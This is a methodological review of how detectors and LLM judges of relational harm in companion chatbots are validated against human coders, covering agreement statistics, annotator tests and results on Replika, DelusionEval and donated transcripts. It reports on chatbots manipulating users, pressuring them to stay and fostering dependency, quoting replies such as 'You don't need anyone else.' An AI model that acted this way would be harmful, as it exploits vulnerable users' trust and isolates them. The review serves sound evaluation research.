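| Harmful compliance | 81.1% | 73.3–91.7% | 0.49 | 24% |
| Protective intervention | 80.0% | 70.0–90.0% | 0.59 | 40% |
| Refusal | 97.8% | 96.7–100% | 0.90 | 13% |

The agreement on harmful compliance means that the three annotators split two to one on 17 of the 60 outputs. If "harmful" was the rarer label, as the automated judge's results on the full benchmark suggest, all three agreed that between four and nine outputs were harmful, and they split on about two to four times as many.

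Tan and colleagues conclude that the low alpha reflects the construct itself as well as any failure of annotation. They argue that harmful help in a relationship need not look abusive or fraudulent, so annotators have to reason about the user's intent and what may follow. In one of their borderline cases, a user writes that the other person is pulling away and asks how to "regain control of the conversation". The agent suggests nothing coercive but partly accepts the aim of control. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that assists manipulation.

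The refusal result partly supports their reading. Refusals were even rarer than harmful outputs, yet their alpha was 0.90, so neither low prevalence nor careless annotators can fully explain the 0.49. But recognising a refusal takes little interpretation, and almost any label that needs judgement would get a lower alpha.

The annotators agreed slightly more often about harm than about protective intervention, but alpha was lower for harm (0.49 against 0.59) because its labels were less evenly divided. If the harm labels had been divided as evenly as the protection labels, the same raw agreement would give an alpha of about 0.61. The difference in alpha is therefore not evidence that harm is more ambiguous than protection.

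One annotator seems to have applied a different threshold from the other two. Those two agreed on 55 of the 60 outputs, while the third agreed with one of them on 44 and with the other on 47, and was therefore the odd one out in 12 of the 17 disputed cases. If the outputs themselves were ambiguous, the dissent would probably be shared more evenly. A pilot round might have revealed the difference, but the paper reports no pilot, training or adjudication, and it defines each label in a single sentence.

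That annotator was not necessarily wrong. Tan and colleagues note that their codebook reflects their own cultural and disciplinary background, and that people elsewhere may interpret secrecy or rapid intimacy differently. If the annotator disagreed because of a difference in background, training would have raised alpha by teaching them to set aside a legitimate view.

*HRGuard*, the follow-up by the same team, comes closest to testing whether a better codebook improves agreement. Two annotators labelled 160 items using the written decision rules described above. Their raw agreement on harmful assistance was 88.8%, up from 81.1%, but kappa was 0.52 and alpha about 0.51. The rules seem at first to have hardly helped, which would support the view that the construct is ambiguous.

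But harmful labels were also rarer in the second study, at about 13% compared with 24% in the first. At 24%, the same raw agreement would give an alpha of about 0.70, so the lower rate may have hidden a real improvement. Or there may have been no improvement, because Tan and colleagues deliberately included many of the software's standard refusals. Under their correction, these counted as harmless whenever an annotator had recognised them as appropriate, and such items are easy to agree on. The two studies also differed in their annotators and conversation length, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

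The first alpha is uncertain because it is based on only 60 items. A rough calculation that treats chance disagreement as fixed gives a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 0.7. Agreement among annotators is evidence of reliability, although Tan and colleagues describe the exercise as a check of construct validity.

A weak codebook seems to me the more likely cause of at least part of the disagreement, mainly because one annotator was so often the only one to disagree. To test this, the team could add a rule for cases such as the request to regain control, train the annotators on it, and have them label new outputs with a reason for each label. If their reasons differed because they had read the rule differently, the codebook would need more work. If they applied the rule the same way but disagreed about what the user intended, better wording wouldn't help, and they would need more of the conversation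 or a "can't tell" label.

Rules can also raise agreement by changing what annotators measure. If the codebook counted every output that contained the word "control", the annotators would agree almost perfectly, but they would only be checking for a word, as a lexicon-based detector does.

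## Agreement between a detector and human coders

Once several people have labelled the same replies, a developer can compare the detector's labels with theirs. Comparing the detector with a second model, or with its own labels from another run, is quicker, but high agreement in either comparison can be mistaken for inter-rater reliability. Two models can make the same mistakes, and a model usually repeats its own mistakes when it is run again.

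### Two models that agree

Suppose that two LLM judges each mislabel 10% of replies. If their errors are independent, they will agree on 82% of the replies. If they mislabel exactly the same replies, they will agree on all of them but be no more accurate. There is reason to expect shared errors, because LLM judges are trained on much of the same text and often receive the same prompt.

Although human coders can also share errors, a developer who uses a detector in their place is claiming that it labels replies as they would. Only labels from people can show that claim to be false. Two automated judges that both flagged every "I'll miss you" would agree perfectly on those replies, even if no human coder flagged any of them.

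*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of comparison on one set of conversations. It tests VERA-MH, an open-source evaluation in which an LLM judge rates how a chatbot responds to users at risk of suicide. The rubric covers some relational behaviour, such as discouraging human support or encouraging reliance on AI instead, though suicide risk is not itself a relational harm.

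Clinicians wrote ten user profiles that varied in suicide risk and in how openly the user would talk about it. LLMs played these users in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5.0 and Gemini 3. Each conversation was limited to 20 turns or 4,000 words. Three clinicians from a group of six, always one psychologist and two counsellors or family therapists, independently rated each conversation. They chose "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant" for each of five dimensions. The LLM judges received the same form and instructions. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, with GPT-4o as the judge unless otherwise noted.

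| Comparison | Alpha | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with itself, over five runs | 0.98 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Four different LLM judges with one another | 0.78 | 0.73–0.82 |
| Clinicians with one another | 0.77 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Clinicians and the judge, counted as one more rater | 0.76 | 0.71–0.81 |
| The judge with the clinicians' consensus | 0.81 | 0.75–0.87 |

GPT-4o differed from the clinicians' consensus far more often than from its own earlier ratings, which it reproduced almost exactly. GPT-4o and another judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also agreed more closely with each other (0.87) than either did with the consensus (0.81 and 0.82). The two models may share some errors, which could explain their closer agreement, although the confidence intervals overlap.

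### The detector as one more coder

The right way to evaluate the detector is to treat it as an additional coder. It labels the same replies under the same codebook, without the human labels in its prompt. The team then compares the detector's agreement with each human coder to the human coders' agreement with one another. An alpha of 0.5 between the detector and a human coder is poor if the alpha between human coders is 0.9, but as good as anyone could expect if that alpha is also 0.5.

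The VERA-MH judge did well by this standard. The judge and a clinician gave different ratings in 232 of 1,350 comparisons (17.2%), about as often as two clinicians did (229 of 1,350, or 17.0%).

The figure of 0.81 is higher than the clinicians' 0.77, but this does not show that the judge outperformed them. The consensus is the rating that at least two of the three clinicians chose, so it contains fewer individual mistakes than any one clinician's ratings. Suppose three coders and a detector each label 90% of replies correctly, with independent errors. The detector will agree with each coder 82% of the time but with their majority label 88% of the time, as would a fourth human coder of the same skill.

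Confidence intervals should reflect how the labels were produced. Five ratings of one conversation are not independent, so Bentley and colleagues resampled whole conversations with replacement and recalculated alpha each time. For a companion app with many replies from each user, a team should resample whole users in the same way.

The team should calculate agreement separately for each behaviour, because pooling behaviours can raise kappa even when coders agree only by chance on each one. Suppose two coders each flag warmth in 90% of replies and control in 10%, choosing the replies at random. Kappa is zero for each behaviour. If the team pools the warmth and control labels, raw agreement is 82%, chance agreement is 50%, and kappa rises to 0.64, only because both coders flag warmth more often than control.

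The main VERA-MH figures pool five dimensions that differ in how often clinicians saw a high potential for harm. Clinicians chose "high potential for harm" in 54% of their ratings of whether the chatbot checked on the user's risk, but in under 1% of their ratings of whether the conversation was supportive. Bentley and colleagues also calculated alpha for each dimension. It varied across dimensions and had wider intervals than the pooled alpha.

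The judge with the highest overall agreement may also not be the one a developer needs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest agreement with the consensus of the four judges (0.82), but it caught 82 of the 106 ratings of "high potential for harm". GPT-5.2 had lower agreement (0.78) but caught 90. A company that wanted to miss as little harm as possible would prefer GPT-5.2, although with samples this small neither difference is certain.

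### Good agreement on simulated users

Clinicians also rated how realistic the simulated users were on a scale from 1 to 5, giving an average of 3.4 for overall presentation and 2.9 for how the user communicated. Some clinicians said the users repeated themselves. The clinicians' assessment of suicide risk matched the level in the user's profile in 72% of ratings, but their assessment of how openly the user disclosed that risk matched in only 37%.

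The second mismatch matters because a user who only hints at suicide is harder to recognise than one who states a plan. The judge agreed with clinicians more closely on conversations with high disclosure and imminent risk than on the others, though these subgroups were small. If the simulated users were more open than real ones, the overall agreement figure would be too high. However, agreement was similar for the more and less realistic conversations, so there is no sign that unrealistic users alone produced the result.

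All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that employed the researchers. They trained together and received general feedback after every 30 conversations, so clinicians elsewhere might agree less. Bentley and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say they do not yet know whether the results generalise to real conversations.

An alpha of 0.81 shows that the judge can apply this rubric to simulated text much as these clinicians do, but it does not measure how well either would perform with real users.

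### The alternative annotator test

Even with the right figures, a developer has to decide whether the detector's agreement is close enough. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical rule for this, which needs at least three coders and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items. For yes-or-no labels, the test works as follows.

1. Leave out one coder, A. For each reply, find the share of the remaining coders who gave the same label as the detector, and the share who gave the same label as A.
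2. Give a point to whichever of the two has the higher share. If they tie, give a point to both.
3. Average each side's points over all replies. Call the results ρ<sub>f</sub> for the detector and ρ<sub>h</sub> for the human.
4. Test whether ρ<sub>f</sub> is greater than ρ<sub>h</sub> − ε, where ε is an allowance for the lower cost of the detector. If it is significantly greater, the detector "wins" against A.
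5. Repeat this with each coder left out, and correct for the number of tests. The detector passes if it wins against at least half of the coders.

Here are four replies with coder A left out.

| Reply | Detector | A | B | C | Point goes to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pressure | Pressure | Pressure | Pressure | Both |
| 2 | None | Pressure | None | None | Detector |
| 3 | Pressure | None | None | None | A |
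| 4 | Pressure | None | Pressure | None | Both |

With three coders and two labels, the detector and A differ in points only when they disagree and B and C agree with each other. Suppose that over 100 replies the detector is ahead on 6, A is ahead on 10, and they tie on 84. Then ρ<sub>f</sub> is 0.90 and ρ<sub>h</sub> is 0.94. The test statistic is

t = (ρ<sub>h</sub> − ρ<sub>f</sub> − ε) / (*s* / √*n*),

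where *n* is the number of replies and *s* is the standard deviation of the difference in points, here 0.40. With ε at 0.2, t is −4.0 and the detector clearly wins. With ε at 0.1, t is −1.5 and the p-value is 0.07, so it does not.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an ε of 0.2 when the coders are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers or students, and 0.1 when they are crowd workers. They reason that experts cost more and give more reliable labels. In the example, the same labels would count as a win against a clinician but not against a crowd worker. Calderon and colleagues accept other values if researchers justify them. A developer should choose a value before looking at the results.

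For rare behaviours, even the smaller allowance is too large. Suppose that 3 of 100 replies contain pressure and all three coders label every reply correctly. A detector that never flags anything does worse than each coder on 3 replies and ties on the other 97. With ε at 0.1, t is −4.1, so the detector wins against all three coders and passes the test with a sensitivity of zero.

In one of Calderon and colleagues' datasets, people had given 89% of summaries the top score for consistency. Mistral-v3, a weak model that also gave the top score most of the time, was the only one to pass on this aspect. Calderon and colleagues propose weighting the items to correct for uneven labels, and a developer who tests for relational harm would need a correction of this kind.

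Calderon and colleagues' results also show why each behaviour needs its own test. One dataset contains ratings of ten aspects of the emotional support that LLMs gave to queer youth. GPT-4o passed on the dataset as a whole, but when they tested each aspect separately, all the models passed on sensitivity, only one or two passed on each of five others, and none passed on the remaining four. These models are now old, but a current model's overall result could hide failures on individual aspects in the same way.

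*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method for projects in which different people label different items. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares alpha before and after. By default, the model passes if the replacement increases disagreement (1 − alpha) by less than 10%, after allowing for sampling error. Because alpha corrects for chance, the detector that never flags anything would fail. In the example with three harmful replies, that detector would lower alpha from 1 to 0.49.

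Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations. Models could fail even when people agreed closely. On the Loneliness dataset, alpha among people was 0.90, but replacing one of their three labels with a model's lowered it to 0.61 or less. On a set of photographs with known correct labels, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

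Passing the test means little when human coders barely agree. In simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. That is a low threshold for reference labels, since Krippendorff would not rely on data with an alpha below 0.667. Omar and colleagues also list bias shared by people and models as a limitation of every test that relies on human labels.

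### Replies with more than one defensible label

Comparisons between a detector and human coders work best when each reply has one correct label. A coder who reads "I'll miss you" after a goodbye may think "pressure" and "no pressure" are both reasonable. If the form allows only one answer, the coder has to pick, and the record will look the same as if the coder had been certain.

*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the usual format, forced choice, in which a coder picks one label, from a response set, in which the coder marks every label that could reasonably apply. Forced choices do not show which other labels a coder found reasonable. If 60% of coders choose "no pressure" and the rest choose the opposite label, all of them may find both labels reasonable and lean slightly one way, or the two groups may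 hold firm and opposite views.

When coders must choose one label for replies that are ambiguous, scoring judges against the majority choice can favor the wrong judge. Suppose that 60 of 100 replies are clear and 40 are ambiguous. Every coder finds both labels defensible for the ambiguous replies, but most choose "no pressure" when they have to pick.

| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Clear replies labelled correctly | 54 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
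| Label given to the 40 ambiguous replies | No pressure | Pressure |
| Agreement with the majority label | 94% | 60% |
| Labels that coders consider defensible | 94% | 100% |

Which judge a company should use depends on its policy. If it wants to block any reply that most coders could reasonably call pressure, Judge Y makes the right decision on all 100 replies and Judge X on only 54. If it wants to block only clear cases, Judge X is the better choice. Judge X looks far better when both are scored against the majority label, although it made six real mistakes and Judge Y made none. A company that relies on that score is choosing between these policies without having discussed them.

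Guerdan and colleagues looked for the effect in Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. One of the rating options combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". Of the five commercial models used as judges, Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored best against the majority label. If 30% of the raters who chose the combined option would also have accepted "toxic", Sonnet would match the human decision on 55% of comments and Mistral Small, another of the judges, on 84%.

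The 30% is an assumption, because nobody had asked the raters for response sets. If the figure were 20% or less, Sonnet would have been the right choice. A metric that compares response sets was also unreliable. With the assumed share at zero, it selected Mistral Small, which matched 6% of the decisions, while Sonnet matched 61%. Developers should therefore compare judges on the decision the judge will make, at a stated cut-off, and collect the response sets instead of guessing them.

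A simple way to record that both labels are reasonable is to give coders a third option for such replies and tell them always to use it. In Guerdan and colleagues' simulations, one rating per item with this option worked as well for selecting judges as three forced-choice ratings. A "can't tell" option is not quite the same, because coders may also choose it when the conversation leaves out something they need to know.

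### How researchers check LLM labels

*Validating LLMs in social science*, the July 2026 review, shows that common practice is far from these comparisons. It covers 27 papers from eight leading journals, in which researchers used LLMs for 50 measurement tasks. In 22 of the papers, covering 39 tasks, researchers compared the LLM's output with labels or scores they treated as a gold standard.

For 30 of the tasks, this standard included annotations or survey answers from people. For six tasks in five papers, the researchers did not report how well their human coders agreed with each other, so readers cannot compare that with the LLM's agreement with the coders. In other papers, the coders' agreement was low or moderate. Researchers most often reported percentage agreement or a correlation, and percentage agreement looks high whenever one label dominates.

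For 16 tasks, some of which also had human labels, the standard came from other software. In eight of these it was an off-the-shelf tool such as LIWC, which counts words in fixed categories, and for six of the eight the researchers had not checked that the tool worked on their material. An LLM judge would score well against LIWC if it responded only to the listed words, and would lose agreement if it correctly recognised indirect pressure.

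Some of the samples checked by humans were also tiny. In one case, researchers checked 50 of 68,000 posts. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of posts, a random sample of 50 has a 61% chance of containing no examples of it.

### One hundred exchanges with Replika

Juneja and Lomidze (2026) checked more labels than that in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, but their study shows that even a few hundred labels can leave much uncertain. They created nine simulated users with depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder, an eating disorder or an incel identity. Gemini 2.5 Flash played these users in conversations with the real Replika app, and a second module checked that each message suited the character. This produced 1,674 exchanges, each consisting of a user message and Replika's reply.

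GPT-5 then labelled the exchanges, classifying 90.9% of Replika's replies as support or mirroring and 15.2% of all replies as harmful. Many of the harmful replies sounded sympathetic. When a depressed user talked about withdrawing from other people, GPT-5 labelled 46.9% of the replies as harmful, including "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you."

To check GPT-5's labels, Juneja and Lomidze annotated 100 exchanges by hand. GPT-5 gave the same label as they did for 84% of Replika's replies. User messages could have several labels, and GPT-5 gave exactly the same set for 72% of them. For harm, they annotated 250 exchanges, and accuracy was 86.8%. They considered this sufficient, given how difficult and nuanced the task was.

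But 84% is less impressive given that GPT-5 labeled 90.9% of the replies "support or mirroring". If the human labels were distributed the same way, a program that gave every reply that label would have been right about 91% of the time. For harm, a program that never flagged anything would have been right about 85% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's accuracy on harm runs from about 82% to 90%, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish GPT-5 from that program. Whether 84% or 86.8% is good also depends on how often two people would agree about the same exchanges.

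The samples are even less informative about rare labels. GPT-5 labelled 23 of Replika's replies (1.4%) as rejecting a request or keeping a boundary. A random sample of 100 exchanges would typically contain one or two of these, and about a quarter of such samples would contain none. That is too few to estimate how well GPT-5 recognises boundary-keeping, although the near-absence of boundary-keeping is one of the study's main findings.

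About 38 of the 250 exchanges would be harmful at the reported rate. If GPT-5 had caught 30 of those, its sensitivity would be 79%, with a 95% interval from 64% to 89%. The overall rate of harm is also uncertain, because an accuracy of 86.8% means that 13.2% of the labels were wrong. The true rate could be anywhere from about 2%, if all the errors were false alarms, to about 28%, if all were misses. Readers need the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives to narrow that range.

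## Results when detectors are tested on real conversations

Juneja and Lomidze tested the real Replika app, but a language model wrote all the user messages. Other researchers have run detectors on conversations with human users. Their figures are hard to compare because the researchers obtained the conversations in different ways and checked different parts of them by hand.

### Replika screenshots from Reddit

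*AICompanionBench* is a public collection of 2,123 excerpts from conversations between Replika and its users, averaging seven messages each. The researchers took the excerpts from screenshots posted to a Reddit forum between January 2021 and January 2026. They asked 20 language models to label each excerpt with one of eight categories of harm, adapted from the Replika taxonomy, or "no harm".

Accuracy ranged from 26% for Llama-3-8B to about 85% for GPT-4o. A program that always answered "sexual behaviour" would have scored about 48%, because that was the category's share of the collection. The definition in the judges' prompt covers both unwanted advances and sexual exchanges that the user enjoyed, so an "unsafe" label doesn't mean the user objected.

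Manipulation was the hardest category. None of the 20 judges reached 80% precision on it, and the best, Qwen3-8B, reached 75%. Control was easier than one might expect for a relational category. Nine judges reached 80% on it, more than on verbal aggression, physical aggression or self-harm, and the best reached 91%.

These precision figures cover only the excerpts that a judge placed in a category. Mistral-medium-3 had a precision of 100% for "no harm", but it gave that label to only 48 of the 465 harmless excerpts. A judge could likewise have high precision for manipulation by flagging a few blatant cases and missing the rest.

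The excerpts had also passed through two rounds of selection. Users chose what to post, as with the Replika taxonomy, and language models then filtered the 43,851 posted excerpts. Three models screened all of them, and three more screened the 8,666 that at least two of the first three had flagged as unsafe. The researchers reviewed only excerpts that at least four of the six models had flagged. Manipulation too subtle for three of the models to flag was therefore excluded, so the benchmark can't show how often judges miss such cases.

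The harmless excerpts passed through the same filter, so they resemble harmful ones. The judges' false-alarm rates on them ranged from 3% to 90%, and most judges would probably do better on ordinary chat. The rates are also hard to reconcile with the filter. At least four of the six filter models had called each harmless excerpt unsafe, and all six were among the 20 judges, so their false-alarm rates should average at least 67%, but the published rates average 45%. The judges had to give a safe-or-unsafe label and, separately, a category, so a model may have answered both "unsafe" and "no harm" for the same excerpt. That could explain the gap, but *AICompanionBench* does not discuss it.

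One annotator supplied the reference labels. Cohen's kappa between the annotator's first labels and the models' most common answer was 0.59. The annotator then revised the labels while looking at the models' answers to produce the final version. This may well have corrected some mistakes, but each label changed to match a model's answer also raised that model's measured accuracy. Because there was no second annotator, it is unknown how many of the changes another person would have accepted.

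### A detector trained on synthetic replies

Akpinar and colleagues, at Microsoft, ran their detectors on the same Replika excerpts. They had built the detectors from 47,062 synthetic replies, with one human annotator checking the labels. The detectors cover eight behaviours. Four are claims by the chatbot to have consciousness, emotions, a physical body or a human life history. The other four are reinforcing attachment, presenting itself as a substitute for human relationships, promising always to agree with the user, and helping the user violate someone's privacy.

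The simplest detector is a linear model. Software converts each reply into a list of 3,072 numbers that represent its content, and a separate formula for each behaviour turns the list into a probability that the reply shows that behaviour. The "cascade" adds an LLM judge, which decides only on the cases the linear model flags. The threshold for flagging is low enough to keep at least 90% of the true cases in a development set. On the synthetic test data, the judge had to assess only 27% of the reply-behaviour pairs.

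The team tested the detectors on about 190 synthetic replies, the 30% of the human-labelled set that it had held back. The cascade had the best F1 score, 79%, compared with 77% for the judge alone and 74% for the linear model. All the detectors did worst on claims of emotion, where F1 was between 53% and 58%. Some of the difficulty comes from the definition, which counts "I miss you" as a claim of emotion but not "I'm happy to help".

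They then applied the detectors to real conversations. The table gives precision, because that is the only measure they could estimate there.

| Detector | Held-out synthetic replies | DelusionEval, public items | Replika excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 76.3% | 65.6% | 38.1% |
| LLM judge alone | 80.1% | 88.4% | Not estimated |
| Cascade | 86.0% | 96.6% | 76.3% |

On the Replika excerpts, the linear model's precision was half what it had been on synthetic replies, while the cascade's fell by about ten percentage points. This is good evidence that the second stage removes many of the false alarms that a model trained on synthetic text raises on real text. The exact figures are much less certain because they come from 100 flagged items spread over six behaviours and two detectors, or about 17 items per behaviour. If 13 of 17 flags are correct, the 95% interval for precision runs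 from 50% to 93%. The average over the six behaviours is less uncertain, but it weights each behaviour equally however often the detectors flagged it, so it isn't the share of flags a reviewer would find correct.

Users had chosen the excerpts, and language models had already classified them as unsafe, so they probably contain far more of the eight behaviours than ordinary Replika conversations do. Precision would probably be lower on ordinary conversations.

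DelusionEval is a collection of real conversations in which people and chatbots showed behaviour linked to delusions. Its public part contains human-labelled positive and negative examples of 29 kinds of behaviour, from which Akpinar and colleagues extracted 177 different chatbot replies. Together, the detectors flagged 91 combinations of reply and behaviour, all of which the researchers checked by hand. The cascade's 96.6% is therefore calculated from fewer than 91 flags. If the public items are clear illustrations of their categories, they resemble golden examples more than a random sample of chat.

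Most of the flags on these items were for claims of consciousness or emotion. A chatbot that claims to be conscious usually says so outright, whereas pressure on the user to stay can take many forms. The high precision therefore mainly reflects how well detection works on a chatbot's claims about itself, because the behaviours closest to relational harm contributed little to it.

### Stage directions

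Replika often describes physical actions between asterisks, as in "\*takes your hand\*". When Akpinar and colleagues ran the LLM judge by itself on the Replika excerpts, it flagged 26.7% of replies for claiming a physical body. Of the flagged replies, 77.1% contained such descriptions, compared with 25.1% of the others. Descriptions of physical contact appeared in 17.6% of flagged replies and 2.1% of the rest.

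The linear model flagged far fewer of these replies. The team had removed requests for role-play from its synthetic data, so the model had little chance to learn this kind of language. Either the judge recognised real claims that the linear model missed, or the judge mistook fiction for real claims. Akpinar and colleagues leave the question open and call for more human annotation.

More annotation may not settle it unless someone first changes the definition. Under the written definition, "my hand is on your back" is a claim to have a body, with no exception for role-play. An annotator who applied the definition literally would agree with the judge, but one who considered what a Replika user believes about the asterisks might not. This question never came up with the synthetic examples because they didn't include this style of writing, which is common on a real companion app.

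### Why sensitivity stayed unknown

None of the real datasets came with labels for the eight behaviours, so Akpinar and colleagues checked only replies that a detector had flagged. Like Zeng and colleagues' audit of flagged messages, this check measures precision but not how many cases the detector missed.

The detectors could have missed many true cases. The Replika excerpts contain 7,637 chatbot replies, which makes about 61,000 combinations of reply and behaviour. If just 1% of the unflagged combinations were true cases, the detectors would have missed about 600.

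The cascade can miss a case at either stage, but the first stage, a linear model, is more worrying because the replies it discards never reach the judge. The linear model's threshold kept at least 90% of true cases in synthetic replies, but it may keep far fewer in text full of role-play. The cascade's sensitivity on synthetic data was 76%, slightly below the judge's 78%, and the difference could be much wider on Replika.

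They also ran the detectors on 10,066 replies from WildChat, a large collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share in return for free access. The cascade flagged 1.5% of the replies and the judge alone flagged 0.4%. These figures look inconsistent because the cascade flags a reply only when the judge does too. The judge's answers vary a little from call to call, but this is very unlikely to account for a rate nearly four times as high, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The flag rates are therefore a poor basis for estimating how common the behaviours are in general use. Such an estimate would also depend on how many of the flags were correct.

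In 705 complete DelusionEval conversations, Akpinar and colleagues also found that after the cascade flagged a behaviour, it was between 3.6 and 7.3 times as likely as usual to flag the same behaviour in the chatbot's next reply. They take this as support for monitoring patterns over a whole conversation instead of single replies.

Flags can also cluster because some conversations are more prone to them than others, even if no reply influences the next. If all the flags were scattered at random within a tenth of the conversations, a reply that follows a flagged reply would be ten times as likely as average to be flagged. False alarms can cluster too, since a user who role-plays in one message will often do so in the next. Clustering is a good reason to look at whole conversations, but it doesn't show that the flags are correct or that the flagged replies build towards harm.

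### Conversations that users donated

Nguyen and colleagues had people label every user message, whether or not a detector had flagged it, so they could estimate sensitivity. They started with 155 transcripts and removed 41 that consisted only of role-played stories, leaving 114.

Five of the co-authors did the coding. They practised on five transcripts in two rounds and discussed their disagreements. In the main round they labelled independently and calculated agreement from those independent labels. They then reviewed everyone's labels together and kept those that a majority supported.

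Signs of overreliance appeared in 63.2% of transcripts but only 9.8% of user messages. Five transcripts contained 61% of the messages with such signs. The behaviour was therefore widespread in a mild form and intense in a few relationships, so a detector's results on these transcripts depend heavily on how those few users write.

The 12 transcripts with observable harm (10.5%) show how hard it is to decide whether a chatbot contributed to a user's distress. One man told his chatbot that his wife was cheating on him, and it asked his name. He complained that it wasn't listening and said he was "completely heartbroken". The coders recorded distress linked to the chatbot, but it is hard to separate the effect of the reply from that of the affair. In another case, a chatbot encouraged a user to see a therapist, and she answered that she couldn't afford one and was beginning to hate herself. Nguyen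 and colleagues list her reaction among the negative emotions that occurred alongside overreliance, although the advice was reasonable.

The list of harms also overlaps with the list of overreliance behaviours. "Dependency" is one of the 35 harms and accounts for 19 of the 117 recorded instances, while "emotional dependence" is one of the 14 behaviours. The definition of the harm requires more, such as reliance that is excessive or reduces the user's autonomy. Still, the overlapping definitions may partly explain why the two occurred together 11 times.

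**Agreement among the coders.** The median alpha was 0.76 across the 36 behaviours and harms for which the team could calculate it, and 34 of these reached 0.60. But 15 of the 36 had only one or two confirmed instances in the whole corpus. Their alphas could change a great deal if one coder had noticed one more message, yet they count as much towards the median as those for behaviours with hundreds of instances.

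The coders had also written the taxonomy they were applying, so they may have shared an understanding of terms like "parasocial trust" that the codebook doesn't fully convey. Their agreement shows that they could apply the definitions consistently. Coders who had only the written definitions might agree less, and a detector works from written definitions too.

Nguyen and colleagues also report raw agreement figures that can't describe the same decisions as their alpha values. They define raw agreement as the percentage of yes-or-no decisions on which the annotators gave the same label. For "autonomy loss", they report 57.6% raw agreement and an alpha of 0.72. With two labels, chance disagreement can't be much above 50%, so if annotators disagreed 42.4% of the time, alpha could be at most about 0.15. The mismatch is even larger for "divorce", with 33.3% raw agreement and an alpha of 0.66.

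Raw agreement and alpha conflict even if "agreed" means that all the coders agreed. In that case, alpha could reach only about 0.66 for autonomy loss and 0.47 for divorce, even if every disagreement had been one coder against four. The two statistics must therefore come from different sets of messages. When calculating raw agreement, the team may have left out many of the messages that no coder had marked, since including them would push the percentage for such rare labels close to 100%. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so readers can't use one column to check the other.

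### Twelve of fourteen behaviours

Nguyen and colleagues built detectors for the 14 overreliance behaviours but not for the harms. They used three openly available models, Gemma 4, Kimi 2.6 and GLM 4.7, and a majority vote of the three. They tested each model and the vote with three prompt styles, and with reasoning mode on and off, which gave 24 configurations per behaviour.

A configuration counted as satisfactory if its F1 for the behaviour was at least 70% and its macro-F1 was at least 80%. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for messages that show the behaviour and the F1 for messages that do not. For 12 of the 14 behaviours, at least one configuration met both criteria.

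The phrase "at least one" makes the result look better than a developer could expect in practice. The team chose the best of 24 configurations for each behaviour and reported its score on the same messages used to choose it, so some of the top scores probably benefited from luck. No single configuration in the published results meets the criteria for more than 10 of the 14 behaviours. Gemma 4 reached 10 with its reasoning mode off and a few worked examples in the prompt.

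The two failures were "no need to talk to others", which occurred five times, and compulsive return to the chatbot, which occurred once. Every configuration missed every case it was given. A company would especially want to know about these behaviours, because they are two of the clearest signs that a chatbot is displacing other people or that a user can't stop. But there were too few cases to learn much about whether a detector could be trained to find them.

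Some of the successes are based on hardly more evidence. Distress at the prospect of losing the chatbot appeared in two transcripts, treating the chatbot as part of one's identity in three, and feeling less alone in four. A detector can do well on 27 messages from two people by recognising how those two people write. For "feeling less alone", one model scored an F1 of 100% while another detected no instances. Every sensitivity reported for this behaviour is 0%, 50% or 100%, which would fit a test with only two positive messages.

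To compare common and rare behaviours fairly, Nguyen and colleagues tested each detector on four negative messages for every positive one. Half of the negatives showed a different overreliance behaviour and half showed none. This is a sensible way to compare difficulty, but, as they acknowledge, precision at that ratio does not carry over to settings where the behaviour is rarer.

How much precision would change in the full corpus depends on which negatives caused the false alarms. The behaviour "genuine companion", in which the user treats the chatbot as a friend or partner, occurred in 3.6% of user messages. Its best detector had a precision of 63% and a sensitivity of 79% in the test. If all the false alarms came from messages with another overreliance behaviour, precision in the full corpus would be about 66%, because such messages are uncommon there. If they all came from ordinary messages,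 it would be about 12%. The published results don't separate the two kinds of error, so either figure is possible.

The detectors also received up to five messages that followed the one they had to label. This is useful for research on finished conversations, but a detector working during a conversation would not have those messages and might do worse.

### Ordinary use on a large scale

People who donate transcripts or post screenshots choose what to share. A company can avoid this selection by analysing its own traffic. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used automated, privacy-preserving analysis on 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. It studied disempowerment, which includes cases where a chatbot might distort a user's view of reality.

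About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability in the user. Roughly one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, which would be an estimated 76,000 conversations a day for a chatbot with 100 million. Actual disempowerment was less common than potential disempowerment. Software development made up about 40% of use but carried minimal risk, so an overall rate doesn't show the large differences between kinds of conversation.

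The large sample makes random error very small, but it doesn't reduce the classifier's own errors. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 300 harmless conversations, false alarms alone would produce the reported rate of severe vulnerability. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is lower than that, researchers would need to test the classifier on about 1,100 conversations that people had labelled harmless, with no false alarms. For a rate of one in 1,300, they would need about 4,850. Vulnerability also describes the user's situation, which the chatbot may not have contributed to.

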